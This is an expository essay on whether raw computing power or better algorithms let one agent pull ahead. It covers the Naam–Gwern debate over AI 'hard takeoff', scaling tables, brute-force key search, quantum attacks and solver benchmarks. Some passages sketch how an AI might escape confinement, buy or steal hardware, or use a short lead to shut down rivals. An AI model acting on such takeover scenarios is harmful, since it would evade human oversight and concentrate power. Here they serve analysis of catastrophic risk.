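# Computing power against better algorithms, and the limits on how much computation an agent can use

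## The dispute over whether hard problems limit powerful agents

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A computer can sort almost any list that anyone would want sorted. For some other problems, the work grows so quickly that a machine that can find the exact answer for thirty items has no hope of finding it for three hundred. In the early 2010s, some writers on AI argued that if the problems that matter are of this second kind, no agent, human or artificial, can get far ahead of the others, because the largest problems they can solve will all be nearly the same size. A common reply is that a powerful agent can use more processors, electricity and time.

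How good that reply is depends on whether sheer resources can outweigh better methods, and on how much computation there is to be had.

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method for solving a class of problems. *Compute* is the amount of computation available or used. People in AI mostly count it in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Amounts of compute differ so much that it is natural to compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. A computer a thousand times faster than another is three orders of magnitude faster.

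How long a program runs depends partly on the *growth rate* of the problem, which is how the number of steps rises with the problem's size, n. If the number of steps grows as n squared, a problem twice as big takes four times the work. If it grows as 2 to the power n, adding a single item doubles the work. Running time also depends on the *constant factor*, which covers the speed of the chips, the quality of the code, and how well the program uses the machine's memory. Complexity theorists leave out constant factors because, for large enough n, an algorithm with a slower growth rate is always faster, though n may not get that large in practice. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a given result. *Brute force* means keeping the method and spending more compute.

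The agent may be a state, a firm or an AI system. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. This wider sense is more useful because organisations own the largest computers.

### Minds as an n-squared problem

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a smarter one and the whole process takes days or less. His second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", added some mathematics. Both posts first ran on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog and were out by February 2014, when Hertling replied with *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014).

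Naam accepted the idea of human-level machines but objected to the speed, arguing that interesting problems do not scale linearly. The main example was chemistry. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, but modelling molecules was still hard. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which nobody attempts for more than a few electrons. Approximate methods exist, but even the fastest and least accurate scale as n squared.

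The original post then extends the argument from molecules to intelligence. Suppose that designing intelligence is also an n-squared problem, and that a team of people has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes the post's conclusion that such an AI could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. With twice the team's ability, the AI can do twice the design work. On an n-squared problem, doubling the work raises the level reached by a factor of the square root of 2, about 1.41. Dividing this by the AI's own level, which is 2, gives 0.71.

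The baseline here is odd, because designers of ability 1 are supposed to produce an AI of level 1, although the example began with a team at 1 producing an AI at 2. Gwern made a simpler objection: the AI could copy itself, and so "design" a machine 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. The figures differ in the updated post on Naam's own site, where the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor manages a further 19%, and the series levels off at twice the first AI's intelligence. These figures follow if the scale starts from what the team achieved. A designer of ability 1 reaches level 2, so a designer of ability P reaches 2√P. The first AI, at 2, builds one at 2.83, which builds one at 3.36, then 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4, where a machine can design only its equal.

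In the passages Gwern quotes, the second post extends this to other growth rates. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had plotted the intelligence of successive AIs, meaning their ability to do AI research, under several assumptions about difficulty. Almost every non-linear assumption gave a curve that flattened out.

The shape of those curves depends not only on the growth rate but also on two assumptions: each generation starts its design from nothing, and each gets the same budget of time and machines. If design work instead accumulates across generations, n-squared difficulty makes intelligence rise linearly and without limit. (If intelligence is the square root of accumulated work, and work accrues in proportion to intelligence, then intelligence increases at a constant rate.) Linear growth is still not an explosion, so the main point survives. Relaxing the fixed budget weakens it more. If design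 work is ability multiplied by hardware, an AI whose hardware doubles every generation also keeps doubling in intelligence (2, 4, 8 and so on), even with n-squared difficulty. The second post acknowledged that the graph left out new hardware arriving over time, though it counted any hardware the AI designed for itself.

Naam also cited the real case of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran the software for designing the next ones, and the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. This is fair evidence against a sudden takeoff, but it does not fit well with curves that level off, because steady doubling is exponential growth. Intel was also not working on a fixed budget while the doubling lasted.

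Other versions of the argument assume steeper growth than n squared. Yudkowsky described one, without endorsing it, as the "intelligence fizzle", in which a linear gain in performance on most interesting tasks takes exponentially more computing power, so returns on an amount of work w grow only as log(w). Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then get only logarithmically more done than one. A similar argument about NP-hard problems appears in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate involving Dvorsky, Naam and a journalist. These are problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, for which nobody knows an exact method that avoids explosive growth in computation in the worst case. The sceptic in the debate said that exponentially more computing power gets you "something like linear progress" on them. Dvorsky answered that massive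 parallelism could make up for any deficiency in processing power.

### A chain of premises

Each of these versions needs further steps to get from "the problem is steep" to "the agent stays weak." Gwern wrote out those steps and argued against them. The table lists the substantive ones; the remaining steps only combine them into the conclusion that AIs will have small long-term effects.

| Step in the argument | Gwern's objection |
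|---|---|
| Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are in difficult complexity classes. | The proofs concern exact, general answers in the worst case; an agent can approximate, specialise or change the problem. |
| Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes. | Solvers have found exact shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities. |
| So the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than the rest. | Constant factors can differ by orders of magnitude, and an agent can add resources. |
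| Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward. | In competition a small edge often takes the whole prize. |
| Slightly greater rewards have small consequences in the long run. | Advantages compound. |
| If each AI has small effects, all of them together do too. | Software copies itself onto whatever hardware there is, and numbers alone could transform a society. |

A chess example illustrates the objection about compounding. Using 2016 ratings, Gwern calculated that the program Komodo would win about 94% of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

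Gwern thinks any one of these objections is enough to destroy the argument. That is right if the argument is meant as a deduction, since a deduction fails if any of its steps fails. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* pointed out that growth rates are still a decent guide to difficulty. The commenter noted that sorting really is easy and simulating quantum mechanics really is hard, especially if one looks at the average case of an approximate answer instead of the worst case of an exact one. Even by that standard, a problem's reputation can mislead. Protein folding was another of the sceptic's examples of a stubborn problem, but AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, later predicted protein structures by learning from known ones, without simulating the physics atom by atom.

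### The brute-force reply

Gwern writes that brute force "is always an option for a powerful agent". The sceptical case, particularly in the second post, assumes fixed resources. That might be true of an AI permanently confined to a single computer, but an AI that cannot get out may not be very intelligent. Agents in the world can acquire more resources. Humanity, thanks to its intelligence, now controls a large fraction of the biosphere's energy. The owner of a supercomputer, or a firm like Google or Amazon with millions of processor cores, can compute things that are out of reach for other agents. Nobody has yet reached a limit to the computation that is possible on Earth or off it. Increases in computing power of thousands or millions of times, together with longer timescales, can therefore overcome a steep growth rate and make the next gain in intelligence possible. Gwern suggests that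 even a few dozen doublings would be plenty for a human-level AI.

Gwern and the sceptic read the same curve differently. The sceptic considers equal increments of computation and finds that each one adds less intelligence than the last. Gwern considers a fixed gain, such as one doubling of intelligence, and looks at how much computation it requires. That amount rises with each doubling, but intelligence need not converge to a limit as long as the agent can keep obtaining enough computation.

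The passage is persuasive partly because it moves quickly through three claims without separating them: that extra resources help, that one agent can get them, and that the limits are far off. Some of these claims could easily be true while others are false.

Whether extra computation helps depends on the problem. If the work grows as n squared, a millionfold increase in computation raises the largest solvable size a thousandfold. If it grows as 2 to the power n, the same increase adds only about twenty items. Other tasks are limited by something besides computation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. If he is right about medicine, complexity proofs and supercomputers have little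 bearing on how long a clinical trial takes, because the trial has to wait for patients to respond.

Whether one agent can get the resources depends on who owns them and how long they take to acquire. The examples offered differ in kind, since Google is a single firm under one management, while humanity's share of the biosphere's energy is controlled by billions of people with conflicting aims. Hertling, who agreed that a hard takeoff was unlikely, described how scarce hardware might slow an AI at the start. In his example, the first AI needs 10,000 computers to run and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each requiring 12 hours of training and testing. With no spare machines to run tests side by side, one round takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs only 100 computers ten years later and a single one ten years after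 that. The extra resources in this example become available to everyone, over decades. Yudkowsky imagined a much quicker route, in which an AI buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware on existing servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

"No limit reached" can mean that computers are still far from what physics allows, or it can make the much stronger claim that nothing stops an agent from getting more computation this year. A firm might be many orders of magnitude short of any physical limit and still be unable to find power for its next data centre. Only the weaker claim is obviously true, but the reply depends on something closer to the stronger one.

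### How far one agent could pull ahead

Work on the other side of the argument now also assumes fixed resources, as the earlier blog posts did. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out a common model in which the research labour of AI systems is compute multiplied by computational efficiency, A, and A grows at a rate proportional to A to the power r. The exponent r is 1 + λ − β, where λ is how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Even with constant compute, efficiency grows faster than exponentially whenever λ is larger than β. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates from past data that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. On that estimate, the feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and dramatically more advanced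 systems could follow within months on the same machines.

If so, an AI could escape the flattening curves without brute force. But the exponent alone does not settle the matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that each iteration of the loop takes time, and that growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote unless that time shrinks towards zero.

The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because it concerns how far the strongest agent can get ahead of everyone else. If hard problems keep all agents close in ability, a reckless or hostile one still faces rivals who can check it. If they do not, a short lead may become decisive. Yudkowsky sketched both extremes. In one, a project only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor gains a large technological advantage and can shut its competitors down. In the other, many similar AIs trade improvements with each other and none gets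 far ahead. Countries today look more like the second case, because knowledge crosses borders and those behind can catch up easily. Early humans and chimpanzees were more like the first, because the improvements in human brains never reached the chimpanzees, who fell further behind.

A rival who learns of a better algorithm can use it at once, but one who learns of a bigger data centre still has to build its own. The two kinds of lead also call for different precautions. Yudkowsky concluded that, for a well-intentioned project to come first, it matters most that it has the smartest researchers if algorithmic advantages are large compared with hardware advantages, and the most computing power if hardware advantages are larger.

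## What extra computation buys on problems of different difficulty

Whether a hardware advantage beats an algorithmic one depends on how fast the work grows with problem size. Suppose an agent can run C steps of computation and a problem of size n takes f(n) steps. The largest problem the agent can solve has size n where f(n) = C. With k times the compute, this limit rises to n′, where f(n′) = k × f(n). If the work grows as n^a, the extra compute multiplies the limit by k^(1/a), but if the work grows as 2^n, it only adds log₂ k to the limit.

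The table below starts from a budget of a trillion steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. The factorial n! in its last row is the number of ways to put n things in order.

| How the work grows | Largest size with a trillion steps | With 1,000 times the compute | With 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (reading through a list) | 1 trillion | 1,000 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |
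| n log n (sorting a list well) | 29 billion | about 780 times | about 640,000 times |
| n^2 (comparing every pair) | 1 million | about 32 times | 1,000 times |
| n^3 (multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, the school way) | 10,000 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2^n (trying every subset) | 39 | 10 more units | 20 more units |
| n! (trying every order) | 14 | 3 more units | 5 more units |

When a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, increasing n by 10 requires about 1,000 times as much computation, however much the agent already has. The factor is the same at n = 40 and n = 400.

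Exponential growth rates vary widely. If the work grows as 1.1^n instead of 2^n, each extra unit of problem size adds only 10% to the work, and a million times the compute extends the largest solvable problem by about 145 units instead of 20. A budget of a trillion steps reaches size 289 instead of 39. Lowering the base from 2 to 1.1 therefore helps far more here than using a computer a million times more powerful, even though complexity theory classes both methods as exponential.

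### When a better algorithm beats a bigger computer

Now take two agents. One has k times the compute of the other but uses an algorithm whose work grows as n^a. The poorer agent has a better algorithm, whose work grows as n^b, with a above b. Measured in the poorer agent's machine time, the rich agent needs n^a / k and the poor one needs n^b. They finish together when n^(a−b) = k, which gives a break-even size of

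n = k^(1/(a−b)).

Below that size the bigger computer wins, and above it the better algorithm does.

Suppose agent A runs k = one million times as many steps per second as agent B, but A uses an n^3 method and B uses an n^2 method. The break-even size is then n = one million. A takes a hundredth of B's time at n = 10,000 and 100 times as long as B at n = 100 million. At break-even, B already needs a trillion steps, and at n = 100 million it needs 10^16, which takes nearly four months at a billion steps a second. If B is limited to fewer than a trillion steps, it can't solve any problem large enough for its better algorithm to make up for A's speed. Cheaper hardware for everybody therefore makes good algorithms more valuable, because more of the problems people can solve are larger than the break-even size.

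A compute advantage runs out at much smaller problem sizes when the agent that has it uses an exponential method. Suppose an agent with a million times more compute uses a 2^n method and the other agent uses an n^3 method. The formula for powers no longer applies, but setting 2^n / 1,000,000 equal to n^3 gives a break-even at about n = 35. At n = 100, the n^3 method takes a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second, while the 2^n method takes 40 million years at a million billion steps a second. Another factor of a million in compute would raise the break-even only to about 57.

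Small improvements in the exponent do less to offset a large difference in computing power. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.81 steps instead of n^3. This method helps when both sides have equal compute. Against an opponent with a million times more, it breaks even only when n is around 10^31, because the exponents differ by just 0.19, and a grid that size is far too large for anyone to store. Sorting falls between these extremes. A crude method that compares every pair of items, running on the computer that is a million times faster, loses to a good n log n method once the list passes about 25 million items, an ordinary size for a database.

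Constant factors change all these figures. If the better algorithm needs 1,000 times as many operations per step, k in the formula becomes 1,000 times larger, and the break-even point between n^3 and n^2 rises from a million to a billion.

### Why hard problems are often easier than their worst case

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. There are (n−1)!/2 possible trips. For 30 cities that is 4.4 × 10^30, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 140 trillion years. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 stores only the shortest route through each subset of the cities to each possible last stop. Its work grows as n^2 × 2^n, so 30 cities would take about 16 minutes on the same computer. That growth is still exponential, and 60 cities would take 130,000 years.

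Yet the record for an exact solution is 85,900 cities, far more than 60, mostly because the cases people have are easier than the worst case. Programs for large tours calculate a lower bound for a whole family of tours at once, meaning a length that no tour in the family can beat. If that bound is longer than the best tour found so far, the program can discard the family without checking each tour in it. This eliminates nearly all tours on real maps and circuit boards, though it might eliminate almost none on the worst possible map.

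An agent that accepts a slightly longer trip can plan routes through far more cities. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was, by 2007, within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre route, that would be less than five kilometres too long. Nobody knows the shortest tour itself, so the figure relies on a lower bound on its length. Where a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a method that Nicos Christofides described in 1976 always finds a tour within 50% of the best one, in polynomial time. If the distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time method can offer such a guarantee unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable.

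Extra computation can also be spent on random trials. In the travelling salesman problem, a program can start from a random tour, swap links until no swap makes it shorter, repeat this from thousands of other random tours, and keep the best result. For yes-or-no questions, repeating a random test can make the chance of error as low as anyone likes. In one standard test for prime numbers, a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 40 independent rounds is below one in 10^24. Gwern remarks that a hardware fault caused by a cosmic ray soon becomes a more likely source of error.

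Sometimes the best move is to change the problem. A delivery firm can open a second depot or divide the cities between vans. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse whose owners paint lines on the floor so that the robots can always locate themselves without solving a difficult machine vision problem.

All this weakens the claim that hard problems stop everyone at nearly the same small size, but it less clearly supports brute force. If an ordinary computer can get within a few percent of the best tour, a supercomputer can improve the result by only those last few percent, and Gwern concedes that the final fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. That improvement may be worth the expense for a courier with thin margins, but it isn't for most people planning a trip.

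An algorithm that is fast on typical inputs can still be slow when an opponent chooses the inputs. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually faster than its rivals, but on some inputs it takes about n^2 steps to sort n items. An attacker who can supply such inputs can overload a server.

### Many machines on one task

So far k times the machines has meant k times the compute. For a single task that is often too generous. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among N machines, the whole job speeds up by

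1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, where s is the fraction of the work that must be done sequentially, no matter how many machines are used. A job that takes 20 hours on one machine, including one hour of sequential work, takes about 1 hour 11 minutes on 100 machines and just over an hour on a million.

| Share of the job that must run in sequence | Speed-up with 100 machines | With 1,000 | With 1,000,000 |
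|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| One part in a million | 100 | 999 | 500,000 |

A fleet of a million machines working on a job that is 1% sequential therefore counts as k = 100 in the earlier formulas. On a 2^n problem, it can handle an input six units larger, while a single machine a million times faster could handle one nearly 20 units larger. When the fleet runs an n^3 method against an n^2 method, the break-even size is 100 instead of a million. Real fleets do somewhat worse, since Amdahl's formula leaves out the time machines spend waiting for each other's messages.

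The formula assumes a job of fixed size, but people with larger computers tend to give them larger jobs. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that the sequential part of a job often stays about the same size while the rest grows, so the sequential share shrinks. A weather simulation on a finer grid, for example, has more cells to divide among processors. A fleet can also work on many separate tasks at once, where the law hardly matters. In Hertling's example of an AI with 1,000 ideas to test, enough machines would cut a round of testing from 12,000 hours to 12. To go below 12 hours, the AI would have to split up a single test or think of a quicker one.

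### Trying every key

Cryptography is the fairest test of brute force. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. The search divides perfectly among machines, because each can try its own range of keys without communicating with the others. But approximate answers are useless, since decrypting a message with a single wrong bit in the key produces gibberish if the cipher is good. There are also no easy typical cases if the owner picked the key at random.

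The Bitcoin network shows roughly how much searching a very large fleet of machines can do. Its machines, called miners, compete for new coins by running trial inputs through a scrambling function, or hash, until one gives an output below a set target. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a rate of 1,038.6 exahashes per second from 27 November 2026, or about 10^21 trials every second. Matching that rate would take about 3.8 million of the newer machines specified in Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026), and they would draw about 14 gigawatts.

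Mining chips can only mine, but suppose that each trial could test one key. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. Dividing by the hash rate gives 3.3 × 10^17 seconds, or 10.4 billion years, to try them all. Finding the right one would take half that on average. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Miners have since switched some machines off as the price of Bitcoin fell. On 6 December Belov reported an expected cut of 6.59% in the mining difficulty, which the network adjusts to match its hash rate. That implies a rate of around 970 exahashes per second, at which trying every key would take 11 billion years.

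Shorter keys fare very differently against the same fleet. DES, an American standard from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys, and the network could try all of them in about 70 microseconds. An 80-bit key would last less than 20 minutes and a 100-bit key 39 years. The defender's costs barely change along the way, because a longer key takes only slightly more work to use, while each added bit doubles the attacker's work. A network a million times larger would still need 10,000 years for 128 bits. (The energy needed to try so many keys has a physical floor as well, which is a separate obstacle.)

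An attacker who understands the cipher better can break it when the million networks cannot. If a hypothetical flaw let the attacker ignore 40 of the 128 bits, searching the remaining 88 would take three and a half days. Searching all 128 bits in the same time would take a trillion times as many computers.

### Public keys and quantum computers

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, in which each user has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. The security rests on a mathematical task that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. RSA-2048 uses a product 2,048 bits long. Elliptic-curve systems rely instead on the discrete logarithm, which roughly means working out how many times an operation on a curve was repeated, given only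 the start and end points.

The lengths of these keys reflect past discoveries of better attacks. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best classical attacks on RSA as subexponential, meaning that the work grows more slowly than any true exponential in the key length but faster than any fixed power of it. The best known classical attack on elliptic curves is still exponential, so RSA keys have to be much longer for the same protection. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference at almost an order of magnitude.

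Attackers can sometimes use one large computation against many victims. Diffie–Hellman, another public-key method, lets two computers agree on a secret by doing arithmetic with a shared prime number, and the part of an attack that takes the most computation depends only on that prime. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan which found that 8.4% of the top million web domains would accept primes of only 512 bits, and that two primes covered 92% of the vulnerable servers. One large computation for each prime would have exposed nearly all of those servers to attack. Brute force is effective here only because someone noticed that the same work could be used against many servers.

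Quantum computers change the growth rate itself for some of these tasks. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time. It factors a number by finding the period of a repeating sequence. For 15, the sequence can be the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7^2 = 49, and the numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can put many powers into a single quantum state, then make the parts of that state interfere so that a measurement gives information about the period. A few repetitions and some ordinary arithmetic are then enough to find the factors.

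Nobody has a machine that can do this at full scale. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and 3.14 days. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, a company that develops the "cat qubits" in the estimate. They assume that a qubit would go about a hundred years without one of the two main kinds of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If such errors occurred about once an hour, the estimate would rise to around 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin would take minutes on fewer than 500,000 qubits of a more conventional design, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

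These forecasts have fallen quickly. *Brace for impact* (2025), a paper on quantum attacks on elliptic-curve keys, traces how better arithmetic and more efficient error correction reduced the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to below a million. Pappalardo and colleagues report that the number of qubits multiplied by the running time in days has dropped by five orders of magnitude over fifteen years. Algorithms, error correction and hardware design all contributed, and the hardware assumptions changed between estimates, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

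For problems without such a pattern, the quantum gain is smaller. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one marked item among N in about 0.8 × √N steps, where an ordinary search needs N/2 on average. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if all it can do is test candidates. A search through 2^n keys becomes roughly a search through 2^(n/2), so doubling the length of the key restores the original protection. Even without a longer key, searching for a 128-bit key would take about 10^19 steps one after another, or 460,000 years at a very optimistic microsecond per step. Extra machines also help less than they do in an ordinary search. A million quantum computers sharing the search finish only 1,000 times sooner, because each one gets the square-root saving on a smaller range.

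The same arithmetic protects Bitcoin mining from Grover's algorithm. Roughly every ten minutes, the network finds a block, the batch of transactions that earns a miner its coins, after about 6 × 10^23 trials. One quantum computer running Grover's algorithm at a microsecond per step would need a week. Babbush and colleagues also consider mining immune to Grover's algorithm, although they consider Bitcoin's signatures exposed to Shor's. No known quantum algorithm solves the travelling salesman problem without exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

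An algorithm with a better growth rate can also have a constant factor so large that it is impractical. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an internal version of its model Claude, on two of the standards meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. These standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that a panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic", meaning that it has a theoretical advantage but needs too much computation to use. It would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but does not know whether they could ever make it practical.

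### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In the months before December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately and testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Security Agency announced the discovery on 2 December without giving details, and Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, according to the statement, have always existed. They do not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute, which rely on different mathematical principles, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers.

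Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed part of this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it concerned algorithms currently in use, but declined to name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the findings had not broken RSA-2048.

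The companies are withholding their methods and have not published how much computation an attack would take, so its practical strength is unknown. Cryptographers consider a system weakened when any attack is easier than the designers intended, even if it would still take far too much computation to carry out. The companies and Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat, and Whitehouse expected any use of the discovery to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals.

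Still, by the Bitcoin calculation, millions of machines running for billions of years could not get through every possible 128-bit key, whereas a flaw in a cipher's mathematics is available to anyone who can find it. The statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. The amount of computation behind the discovery is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much the insight depended on hardware.

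Defenders are responding by changing algorithms. The National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The British centre kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse told organisations that had treated the date as optional to stop.

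## Hardware and algorithms compared in chess, optimisation and forecasting

In theory, a better algorithm beats a faster machine once the problem is large enough. Several researchers have measured how often this happened in practice. Sherry and Thompson made the broadest survey in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), collecting 113 "algorithm families" from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family is a group of exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. For each family, they calculated how many steps the oldest and newest methods take in the worst case and converted the ratio to a yearly rate of improvement. They measured hardware improvement using processor scores on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

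| Size of the problem | Median improvement in algorithms per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion. But few families are close to the median. Just under half hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one.

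Algorithms also improve in jumps. The obvious way to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers is to add up every possible run, which takes about n^3 steps. Ulf Grenander found a method that takes about n^2, a millionfold gain on a list of a million numbers. Algorithm families average only 1.44 improvements after the first method, whereas processors got faster nearly every year, so an agent can plan on buying faster machines but not on a discovery like Grenander's.

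The rates for large problems need some caution, because part of the measured progress is an improvement on calculations that nobody ran. For a billion items, a first method that takes n^2 steps would need 10^18 steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps a second. Ignoring constant factors mattered less. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the algorithm families and got nearly the same gains, although fast matrix multiplication is a known exception. They left out approximate methods, which people often use on hard problems.

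### Old programs on new machines

Another approach is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of determining whether any combination of true and false values meets a given set of logical conditions. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. The old machine was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

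| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine averaged 94 problems and old solvers on the new machine averaged 80, a modest advantage for algorithms. The two teams tied at 124 when every problem solved by at least one team member was counted. From a starting average of 53, new hardware alone added 27 problems and new algorithms alone added 41, but both together added 138. MapleSat, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved fewer problems on the old Pentium than siege did on the new Xeon. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's developers had tuned it for modern machines.

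The result depends heavily on which solvers are chosen. All six record why a partial assignment failed so that they can avoid the same failure later. Two other solvers from the period, Satz and SATO, solved only 9 and 19 problems on the 2019 machine, and a hardware team made up of programs like those would have lost badly. However, Fichte and colleagues allowed only one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory, which kept the new machine from using much of its advantage over the old one.

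For commercial optimisation software the gap is wider. In a linear program, the goal is to find the cheapest mix of quantities, such as the output of each power station, that satisfies a set of linear constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as numbers of aircraft, and this requirement makes the problem NP-hard. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer and took the fastest in each group for each problem. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern computer.

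Over two decades, hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms improved by a factor of about 9 for linear programs and 50 for mixed-integer programs, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms for linear programs but less for mixed-integer ones, although the same software packages often solve both.

The factor of 50 covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. A standard 2017 collection has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could finish even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues chose not to combine these cases into a single average, because the result would depend on the time limit set for the old solvers. On this collection, the apparent speed-up was 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

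Some of the gain credited to algorithms came from hardware, though, because the new solvers could use eight cores while the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on these public test problems. Even so, it seems unlikely that faster machines could have produced the same gain. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so on a machine 12 times slower they would have failed to solve only those 14. They solved nearly all the others fairly quickly or not at all. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. That has begun to change for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

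### Chess engines across hardware generations

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that a desktop computer from 1994 would have been enough to match Kasparov if it had run a modern program. Hippke took Stockfish 8, released in 2016, and cut the number of positions it could examine until it played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 on the Elo scale. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% of the points against them.)

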